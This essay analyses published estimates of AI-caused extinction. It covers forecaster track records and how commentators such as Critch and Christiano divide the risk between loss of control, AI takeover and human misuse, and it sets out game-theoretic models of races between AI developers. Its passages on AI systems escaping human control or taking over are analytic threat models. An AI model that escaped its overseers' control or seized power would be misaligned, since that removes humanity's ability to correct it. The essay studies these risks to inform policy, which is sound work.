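In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

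Experts made some large errors too. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Most forecasters did correctly expect little effect on employment or economic output by now.

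The persuasion tournament's own record is similar. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* tournament, the Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. Four concerned AI progress:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
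| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' caution made them more accurate on green technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the experts expected 0.60 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on long-term risk, so there is no reason to prefer the 0.38% or the 3% based on these results.

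A tempting conclusion is that superforecasters must have underestimated extinction as badly as they underestimated progress. But the sceptics in the disagreement study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If only powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, becoming certain that it will arrive would hardly change their answer:

0.12% / 0.9 = 0.13%

Their optimism is mainly about what happens afterwards, and no mathematics benchmark tests that.

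Speed could still matter, because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel's median estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% when the question specified no rate. An expert who learned that progress would be rapid might therefore double her estimate. If the superforecasters of 2022 also doubled theirs, their estimate for extinction would rise from 0.38% to 0.76%, still only about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%.

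That adjustment may be too small. The sceptics expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and the end of human dominance, and progress in 2025 and 2026 makes so long a gap harder to believe. Todd's results are a good reason to defer less to superforecasters on AI. An average that gives them most of the weight, such as the 17.42% estimate, needs some justification beyond their record in other fields. But their errors about AI progress are not evidence for a probability of 25%, let alone 90%.

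The median superforecaster on the Institute's 2026 panel gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Some panel members expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, so for them the low figure for catastrophe depends on governments responding to warnings.

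### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore all of these extinction estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with similar past cases, a tested theory or a good record, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI. The past cases people suggest, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are little help in judging whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. There is no tested theory comparable to the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. A good record at predicting elections doesn't show that a forecaster can predict an event so unlike an election.

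Rare events cause a further problem, because a forecaster can exaggerate them for years without losing many points. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance. A forecaster who says 1% will almost certainly get a Brier score of 0.0001, which is very nearly perfect. She could do that 700 times and make up the loss on a single ordinary question, by saying 70% where her rival says 60% about something that then happens:

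(0.4² − 0.3²) / 0.01² = 700

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure which is better using Brier scores. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is undetectable.

This goes too far. Their trillion assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and on their other assumptions about 80,000 questions would be enough. A direct check takes fewer still. If someone has said 1% about 300 unrelated events and none has happened, there is less than a 5% chance that her forecasts were right:

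0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

Forecasters' ability to predict human extinction is hard to test, mainly because nobody has 300 settled questions about similar events. AIRO's smaller harms could eventually supply hundreds of questions about AI accidents, which would be more relevant but still wouldn't test forecasts of extinction itself.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman questioned put it at about one in 100. Price argues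 that doing nothing is also a choice, and that decision-makers often have only rough, disputed expert judgements to guide them.

Price accepts that the analogy is imperfect, because the Challenger engineers had designed the rocket boosters they were worried about. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence. Price also considers the objection that his principle would let any invented catastrophe stop any project, and he answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. This doesn't fully address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the figures have no sound basis, whatever their size.

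The two sides mainly disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a speculative belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore look for reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, and treat possible underestimates as outside their subject. Price puts the burden on those who would dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring it could kill everyone.

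Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a probability alone cannot justify a costly law. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied that if these risks are too uncertain to estimate, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase them. Narayanan and Kapoor's more cautious proposal, to prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, is easier to defend. The same reader added that such policies should also be good if the risk is high.

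For many decisions, the difference between 0.38% and 3% may matter less than it seems. A policy that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth would save, on average, about 3 million of the eight billion people alive by the superforecasters' figure and 24 million by the AI experts'. Either would justify heavy spending. One sceptic in the disagreement study similarly said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same policy response as a 25% chance.

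The arithmetic doesn't show whether the policy would really cut the risk by a tenth, and neither does a single p(doom). Harford tells of a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether customers would want it in mainframes or laptops. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available but recommends that policymakers use other ways of expressing uncertainty alongside probabilities. The Institute has begun to ask AI models how the risk would change under different policies. Those forecasts are preliminary and will be as hard to check as the rest, but they do bear on which policy a government should choose.

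## How commentators divide the risk between AI and human causes

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a company builds a misaligned AI system capable of killing everyone, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance that nobody stops the release. The risk of extinction is then:

0.4 × 0.5 = 20%

Either aligning the system or stopping its release would remove the whole 20% risk. An engineer who blamed all of it on misalignment and a regulator who blamed all of it on the failure to stop the release would therefore both be right. Each cause has a 100% share, so the two shares add up to 200%.

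Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when they ask how much of a disease a particular cause accounts for. Their measure is the attributable fraction, which is the proportion of the risk that would disappear along with the cause:

attributable fraction = (risk − risk without the cause) / risk

Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body cannot properly break down one component of protein. Children with it who eat an ordinary diet usually develop severe intellectual disabilities, but a special diet from birth largely prevents them. The epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland used this example in a 2005 paper on causation. The disabilities can be attributed entirely to genes and also entirely to diet, so there is no reason to expect the shares attributed to different causes to add up to 100%.

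If there is also a 10% chance that a terrorist group uses an obedient AI to kill everyone, which requires no misalignment, the total risk is 30%. This assumes, for simplicity, that the two disasters never threaten the same future, so preventing one does not expose anyone to the other.

| Cause removed | Risk that remains | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 67% |
| Failure to stop the release | 10% | 67% |
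| Terrorist use of obedient AI | 20% | 33% |

The 30% divides by route into 20 points for the misaligned system and 10 for the terrorists. The 20 points don't divide this way between misalignment and the failure to stop it. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out joint results, would assign 10 points to each, but that is only a convention. It would assign the same 10 and 10 if misalignment had a 25% chance and the failure to stop it an 80% chance.

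Commentators who give two figures that add up to a total have nearly always divided the risk by route to extinction. Coordination failures can contribute to both routes, so their share of the risk may be much larger than either figure.

### Critch's two stages

In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20%. He gave 15 to 25% to extinction by an out-of-control "singleton", a single AI system that no one can rival. He gave about 50% to extinction from "multi-polar interaction-level effects" some years after developers build AGI systems that are individually "safe", meaning that they obey their creators and users. These add up to 65 to 75%, leaving 5 to 15 points of the 80% extinction risk unassigned.

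His estimate for the singleton, the route that sounds most technical, was 10 to 15% until he saw Microsoft releasing its AI models in a way he considered reckless. He then raised it in response to the company's behaviour rather than to a discovery about the technology.

Critch also thought humanity had less than a 10% chance of surviving without a major international effort to regulate AI. For his overall figure to reach 20%, he must have given such an effort at least a one-in-nine chance, even if it were certain to succeed:

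1/9 × 100% + 8/9 × 10% = 20%

By 2024 he had become more pessimistic. He gave these figures in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, for a total of 85%:

| Stage | Chance of extinction | When most of that risk becomes unavoidable | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | By 2030 (28 points) | Before 2040 |
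| Humanity gradually cedes control to AGI afterwards | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

(In a reply to a reader, Critch quotes the post with 44 points in the second row. The post now has 40, which is the correct figure for 80% of 50%. The 35%, 50% and 85% are the same in both.)

The 50% sounds less alarming than it is. Critch means an *additional* 50 points out of all possible futures, but only 65% of futures get past the first stage. For people who do get past it, the risk is:

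0.50 / (1 − 0.35) = 77%

Treating the 50% as the risk after surviving the first stage would give a total of 67.5%, not Critch's 85%. His 2023 figures imply a second-stage risk of 59 to 67% for those who survive the first stage, over a longer period. So he had come to see the gradual route as more dangerous for anyone who reaches it. But its share of the risk he assigned to the two routes fell from 67–77% to 59%, because his figure for early loss of control had also risen.

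Some futures fit both rows. For example, an early AGI system might escape human control and then build an economy of machines that slowly makes the planet uninhabitable. Critch explained in the same reply that he counts this under the 35%, because once humans have lost control they can't prevent what follows. The 50% covers only futures in which no early AGI system escapes human control.

This rule prevents double counting, but it sorts disasters by when control is first lost, regardless of what led to the loss. If a race between companies led to it, the disaster still falls under the 35%. He also thinks government regulation could reduce the 35% more than anything else could, in particular a strict ban on fully automated AI research that leads to an uncontrolled intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI). If governments could prevent every disaster in the 35%, coordination would account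 for all 85 points instead of 50.

### What solving alignment would change

Critch's figures also imply that solving alignment would help surprisingly little. Suppose researchers make sure that the first AGI systems never escape control. The 35% of futures that would have ended there now continue to the second stage, and if they face the same 77% risk as the others, the total only falls from 85% to 77%. The attributable fraction for the first stage is about a tenth:

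(85 − 76.9) / 85 ≈ 10%

For the second stage the fraction is 59%, because removing that stage leaves the 35%. The two fractions add up to only 69%, whereas in the example of the misaligned system they added up to 200%. The missing 31% consists of futures that the second stage would destroy if the first did not. Similarly, curing one of a patient's two fatal diseases may not save her.

This depends on the assumption that the rescued futures are as dangerous as the rest. They might be safer, because a society that can align its first AGI systems may also be better at managing an economy full of them. If they faced a 40% risk instead of 77%, solving alignment would bring the total down to 64%, a reduction of about a quarter:

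0.50 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 64%

The economist Noah Smith argued in the other direction in 2026, telling Shapira that his p(doom) had risen because he had come to see an obedient "genie" as more dangerous than a "god". On that view, alignment in the narrow sense of obedience removes one risk and increases another. If the second effect were larger, alignment would raise the total risk, so its share of the total would be negative.

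Shapira (2026) separates the two problems in *Will AI actually destroy humanity*. He argues that developers will not align the first superintelligences, and that the result would be lethal even if they did. If both claims are true, neither better alignment research alone nor a plan that deals only with what happens afterwards can save humanity.

### Whether the 50% is a failure of coordination

Critch's 2024 explanation for the second stage of his estimate relies heavily on people who are willing to see humanity replaced, though this stage is the part people most often associate with coordination. He expects 1 to 10% of humans to tolerate an economy that no longer serves people, and to gain power from it until they die too. He calls this attitude "successionism". Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimates that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%,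 are comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals.

Some of the motives Critch lists are ordinary. A person may care more about her own goals or her group's than about humanity, or may pursue a short-term goal and ignore what comes later. Critch compares such people to tobacco companies and to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. Their behavior fits the usual idea of a coordination failure, since they don't want the disaster but each gains by contributing to it. Other motives on his list don't fit that idea, because someone who thinks humanity deserves to die out, or who regards AI systems as humanity's children and rightful heirs, would be getting what she wanted.

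In those cases, it is more accurate to say that the rest of humanity fails to coordinate against a minority. An agreement that would prevent the outcome if everyone feared it might not work on people who welcome it. Critch's numbers do not show how much of the 50% depends on such people. His 1 to 10% is an impression from private conversations, and people who say that humanity should give way to AI may not be prepared to act on it.

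One reader doubted that the second stage could happen, arguing that any AI capable enough to cause extinction by escaping control would also make quicker ways of killing everyone possible. Even if developers solved the control problem, the deliberate or accidental use of some weapon would probably kill people long before the economy did. Critch agreed that quick disasters dominate if extinction has to happen within about ten years, but he disagreed about the years up to 2050. The objection therefore counts more against the slow mechanism than against his claim that most of the risk remains after developers have learned to control their systems.

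Other replies were about which of the two figures should be larger. One person, whose probabilities were lower than Critch's, agreed that early loss of control need not be the larger risk, partly because overseeing the first systems may be technically easy and partly because frightened people would probably prevent an intelligence explosion. Another replied that the heads of the major AI companies were trying to cause one. Although the 35% was supposedly the technical risk, this dispute over it was largely about what people would do.

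A commenter in another discussion divided the risk much as Critch does but gave a different total. The commenter put the risk at about 20 to 30% with substantial efforts to prevent disaster, and thought most of it came from complex systems of many AIs and an economy that no longer depended on humans.

### Christiano and the contest entry

*Graphical Representations* of a p(doom) sound unpromising, but Christiano's 2023 estimate has enough parts to need them. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* includes the following figures:

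| What happens | Chance | Chance that most humans die this way |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems built by humans take over | 15% | — |
| Those systems do not take over, but build smarter ones, and a takeover follows later | 7% | — |
| All AI takeovers | 22% | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism | 9% | 9% |
| Humanity spoils its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% | — |
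| Total | 46% | 20% |

AI takeover makes up 48% of Christiano's total probability of doom, so slightly more than half involves no takeover. For mass deaths alone, takeover accounts for 55%. His answer to whether AI itself is the main danger should therefore depend on whether a dystopia counts as doom.

He warned readers not to rely on these estimates. Only the 15% was related to his day job, and he had thought about the rest "a bit in passing", so the part that concerns human failure is the part he had examined least. He also said that his numbers varied from day to day and should be treated as having half a significant figure, so the difference between 48% and 52% is not meaningful.

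A more useful comparison came up when a reader asked about the risk without any intervention. Christiano put the chance of takeover by systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, compared with his 15% given the efforts he actually expected. By this estimate, human effort prevents 70% of the takeover risk:

(50 − 15) / 50 = 70%

He doubted, however, that "no effort" was a coherent condition. A company that wants its product to work will do some of the same things as one that fears an AI takeover, and it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation. Calculating an attributable fraction requires a comparison with a world without the cause, and nobody can describe that world well in this case.

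Another forum writer, comparing their estimates with Christiano's, gave 24% for takeover and 31% for doom overall. If all the takeovers count as doom, they make up 77% of it. The writer gave other disasters so little probability because they thought the world was robust and that derailing it would take active effort. This disagreement about robustness is more fundamental than the totals suggest, since people who think civilisation is fragile should expect powerful AI to ruin it in many ways, whether or not the systems obey, while those who think it is robust will mostly fear a capable opponent.

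An essay entered in a contest that Open Philanthropy held in 2023 offers an unusually even split. Its estimates assume that someone develops AGI by 2070:

| | Humanity never recovers | Humanity recovers | All catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through loss of control | 5.7% | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Without loss of control | 6.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% |
| Total | 11.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |

(The rows and columns do not all add up exactly because of rounding.)

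The essay starts from a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe, based on Metaculus forecasts and a model of when AGI might arrive. It then sorts the catastrophes by how fiercely companies and states compete, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. For each combination, it estimates how often humans would have lost control and how often humanity could recover.

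About two-thirds of their catastrophes involve no loss of control. These include pandemics that people engineer with AI and nuclear wars that AI makes more likely. But humanity recovers from most of them, whereas it fails to recover from 63% of the catastrophes in which it loses control:

5.7 / 9.1 = 63%

6.0 / 16.9 = 36%

This explains how people can agree on the facts but disagree about the main danger. An official planning for large disasters in general would see mostly human causes in these estimates, while someone concerned only with permanent disasters would see an even split between AI and human causes.

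The even split could easily change, though. A reader pointed out that biosecurity programmes already defend against engineered pandemics, and that the essay omits cyberattacks. If existing defences halved the 6.0%, loss of control would make up about two-thirds of the permanent risk. The authors conceded that they had relied on published literature and could have done better by speaking to some researchers.

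Competition also affects both rows. In worlds where AI improves slowly and one system comes to dominate, the scheme assigns misalignment a 60% chance under intense competition and 50% under mild competition. But every branch assumes that a catastrophe has already happened. The scheme can therefore show which kinds of catastrophe competition makes more common, but not whether milder competition would reduce the original 26%, which matters more for judging how much risk comes from races between developers.

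Putting the splits side by side makes them look more alike than they are:

| Estimate | Loss of control or takeover | Other routes | Other routes as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2023 | 15–25% | About 50% | 67–77% |
| Critch, 2024 | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | 24% | 52% |
| Contest essay, 2023 | 5.7% | 6.0% | 51% |
| Forum writer | 24% | 7% | 23% |

For Critch, the other routes are gradual extinction; for Christiano, they are mostly war, terrorism and dystopia; and in the contest essay, they are mainly deliberate or accidental misuse. Some futures could also be classified either way. If people hand the economy to obedient systems and later can't take it back, Critch counts that under other routes, while Christiano might well count it among the 7% of later takeovers. The three shares are similar but measure different things, so averaging them would make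 no sense.

### Amodei and Aaronson

Some commentators combine several causes in one estimate without saying how much each contributes. In a 2023 interview Amodei gave a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. CryptoRank's *AI CEO warns of a 25% chance of catastrophe* says he had in mind both that the technology itself might malfunction or turn out to be misaligned and that people, organisations or states might misuse it, including in ways that lead to conflict. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he gave 25%, the top of that range, on stage two years later.

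These figures are compatible with almost any division. Amodei could believe that misalignment contributes 20 points and misuse 5, or the reverse. A policymaker would probably want to know which, since testing the systems themselves would matter more in the first case and controlling who can use them in the second. It is also unclear whether Amodei's second category includes Critch's second stage, in which obedient systems do what their owners ask, possibly without misuse by any single user. If it doesn't, Amodei's total leaves out the route to which Critch gives the most weight.

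In October 2026, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a wider range of 5 to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. He included all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a "causal role". This is a broad criterion, because armed forces may use AI for almost everything by the time of a future nuclear war. AI would then play some causal role in nearly any such war, including one that would have broken out without it.

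An invented example shows how much that matters. Suppose the chance of a war that destroys civilisation is 10% without AI and 14% with it, and that AI plays some part in every war in the second case. Under the "causal role" rule, AI gets the full 14 points. Its attributable fraction is much smaller, because removing AI removes only four:

(14 − 10) / 14 = 29%

Both answers are valid. The 14% estimates the likelihood of a disaster involving AI, and the four points measure how much AI adds to the danger. Only the second figure indicates what people could gain by restricting AI. Aaronson's range fairly reflects the uncertainty in the definition, but its upper end is not an estimate of the risk that AI will decide to kill everyone.

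### A technical cause with a political remedy

Yudkowsky and Soares see little use in dividing the risk into technical and human causes. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it, because even a more responsible developer would not know how to control it. They see the danger as technical, but the remedy they favour, a worldwide ban, would require very difficult international coordination.

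There is no contradiction in this, because "coordination" can mean an agreement to build carefully or an agreement not to build. Two imaginary people, Nadia and Omar, disagree about the value of the first:

| | Developers race | Developers agree to be careful | Everyone agrees not to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's estimate of the risk | 95% | 90% | 0% |
| Omar's estimate of the risk | 40% | 10% | 0% |

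Nadia attributes about 5% of the risk to racing, because she thinks careful developers would probably destroy the world too. Omar attributes 75% of it to racing. Both think that an agreement not to build would remove all of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to Nadia, and people who hope that time and caution will be enough are closer to Omar. Nadia and Omar disagree about how much safer a careful developer would be, and asking either of them whether coordination is "the cause" would hide that disagreement.

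That disagreement also affects how to judge the belief Coxon described inside the companies, that stopping would only help a competitor. This could be a good reason to continue if Omar's figures are right and one's own company really is more careful. It is a poor reason if Nadia's figures are right, because letting a less careful company take the lead would raise the risk by only a few points.

Stuart Russell, quoted on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes both causes. He calls the AGI race "a race towards the edge of a cliff" and considers it worse than the Cold War race for larger nuclear bombs, because whoever wins might well cause human extinction, since "we have no idea how to control systems more intelligent than ourselves". On this account, companies keep going because they are competing, and the race is dangerous because nobody knows how to control what they are building. Which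 cause people blame depends on what they take for granted, just as they usually blame a fire on the spark because oxygen is always there. Those who take competition for granted will blame the lack of control over AI, while those who regard the technical problem as a fixed fact of nature will blame the companies.

Definitions can have the same effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an "extinction doctrine" whose supporters expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. They count both a sudden takeover by a single system and a gradual surrender of control as AI replaces humans throughout the economy, politics and society. By that definition, both of Critch's stages are loss of control, which then accounts for all of his 85%. By his own definition, it accounts for 35 of the 85 points, or 41%, although the forecast is the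 same.

Amadori and colleagues contrast this with a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters also expect superintelligence soon but think its operators will be able to control it. The first country or company to build it could then disarm all its rivals. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and differ mainly on the technical question of whether anyone can control it. The answer largely determines whether the greater danger comes from the AI itself or from its owner.

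In the discussion of Critch's 2024 post, one reader objected to the political remedy, arguing that a worldwide halt to large training runs would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms. As hardware also improved, dangerous AI would become possible in small data centres within ten years, and later on home computers. Governments would have to inspect each other's secret military sites and confiscate personal machines, which this reader thought they would never do. If so, the zeros in the last column for Nadia and Omar depend on an agreement that nobody can enforce. A ban with only a 50% chance of holding would reduce Nadia's 95% to 47.5%, still a far larger reduction than she expects from careful development. Another reader accepted that a ten-year pause would be difficult, but thought that even one year would substantially improve humanity's chances of staying in control.

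## Formal models of competition between AI developers

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of how careful AI developers will be when a rival could overtake them. In these models, precautions slow developers down, so competing developers take fewer of them and a technical failure becomes more likely. This question is separate from Nadia and Omar's disagreement, which is about how much safer it is to build AI carefully.

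### Racing to the precipice

Many later models respond to one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built from five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
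- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so when *e* = 1, losing to a rival that succeeds is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and µ = 1 that know nobody's capability, including their own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and can expect a payoff of 0.5. If one of them drops to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.54. The other team has the same reason to cut. The cutting stops when both reach 0.5, because neither then gains by moving alone:

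Stay at 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Cut to 0.4: 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238

Rise to 0.6: 0.405 × 0.6 = 0.243

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. The risk of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a general formula in which the payoffs in this model rise in proportion to average safety, so the race leaves every team worse off on average.

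Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
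| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity between teams raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. The risk falls when skill matters more, because a team gains less by cutting corners on safety.

The effect of knowledge is more surprising. When everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's, and it stops being worth the danger when:

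*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*) × *s*, which gives *s* = Δ / *e*

At *e* = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. Teams that didn't know how close they were would take less risk.

All of this assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe. If even the fullest precautions work only one time in ten, every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so the two teams in the first row still choose 0.5 when they know nothing. But the race now raises the risk from 90% to 95% instead of from 0% to 50%. Those are Nadia's figures. How much risk a race adds therefore depends on how well full precautions work, which is a technical question outside the model.

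### When disaster is worse than defeat

In the 2013 model, a team with maximum enmity considers losing the race as bad as destroying the world. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

A simplified version shows what changes. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a catastrophe costs C. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time (an invented figure). One state's expected payoffs are then:

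| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.135C |
| **Race** | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as a win is good (C = 1), a state does better to race whether its rival races or pauses. Once C passes about 2, it does better to pause if its rival pauses. If the rival races, pausing is better only when C is above about 22, because the rival will probably win and impose nearly the same risk on everyone. Between about 2 and 22, each state does better to match its rival, so the obstacle to a mutual pause is mistrust.

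Roussel and colleagues find the same three situations in their full model, and a fourth in which the leading state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. A race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. The researchers conclude that a moratorium can serve each state's interests if its leaders consider a catastrophe bad enough. The simplified version gives the same result for leaders who think extinction is hundreds of times worse than victory is good.

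*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) seems to contradict this. Its main result is that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether players race. The right-hand column of the table shows how this can happen. Its two C terms are almost equal and would cancel if they were exactly equal. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect". It also finds that a higher risk widens the range of conditions in which rational players deploy a system even though they expect to lose by it.

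The two results differ because they make different assumptions about how a rival responds when a developer holds back. If the rival will certainly build the system, and just as dangerously, then stopping saves nobody. This is close to what Coxon says researchers at the AI companies believe. If a pause can lead the rival to pause too, C no longer cancels out.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any moment. In the simplest version it strikes at a constant rate λ. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on λ:

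- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety knowledge is stable.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.3 is too low to stop the race. If safety research sped up to *g* = 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same rate would stop it.

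This offers limited comfort, because a "low" rate of disaster here means low compared with the profits from racing. If the rate is constant and above zero, firms that race for ever will eventually meet disaster. They race anyway because they care less about distant profits than near ones, and because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted the harm to society.

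### Rivals' secrets and extra rivals

Later work mostly weakens the 2013 result that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) trace this result to the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. When luck also affects who wins, public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer than when each team knows only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less hard. Public knowledge remains more dangerous only when a small lead nearly guarantees a win.

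Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy is harmful, but for a different reason. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build a large lead before its rival notices. When the risk is moderate, pacing lasts only if the rival notices soon enough. Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk they take. Firms that keep watching each other can also respond to a broken promise, which gives each firm a reason to keep its promises. Real AI companies release models repeatedly and follow each other's releases closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide.

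Emery and colleagues drop a second assumption, which was that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. They find that the risk rises as the losers' systems contribute more of the danger. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which cut more corners, and every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

The newer models mostly give the same result as the old one on the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, agree that the advantage of being first can lead firms to deploy too early, but they find that a firm may also hold back to learn from its rivals' experience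 at no cost, so that too few firms enter the market.

### How much a race might add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) quantifies the race among three companies in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It gets the full commercial benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds.

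| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule sets the best pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may delay them by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| One company adopts the slow pace alone | — | 57% |

By the measure of attributable fractions, racing accounts for 92% of the risk if the alternative is the best common rule, but for only 37% if the rule can buy no more than a year:

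(75 − 6) / 75 = 92%

(75 − 47) / 75 = 37%

The 6% also requires something close to a halt, with companies spending 0.06% of their computing power on capability research instead of 50%.

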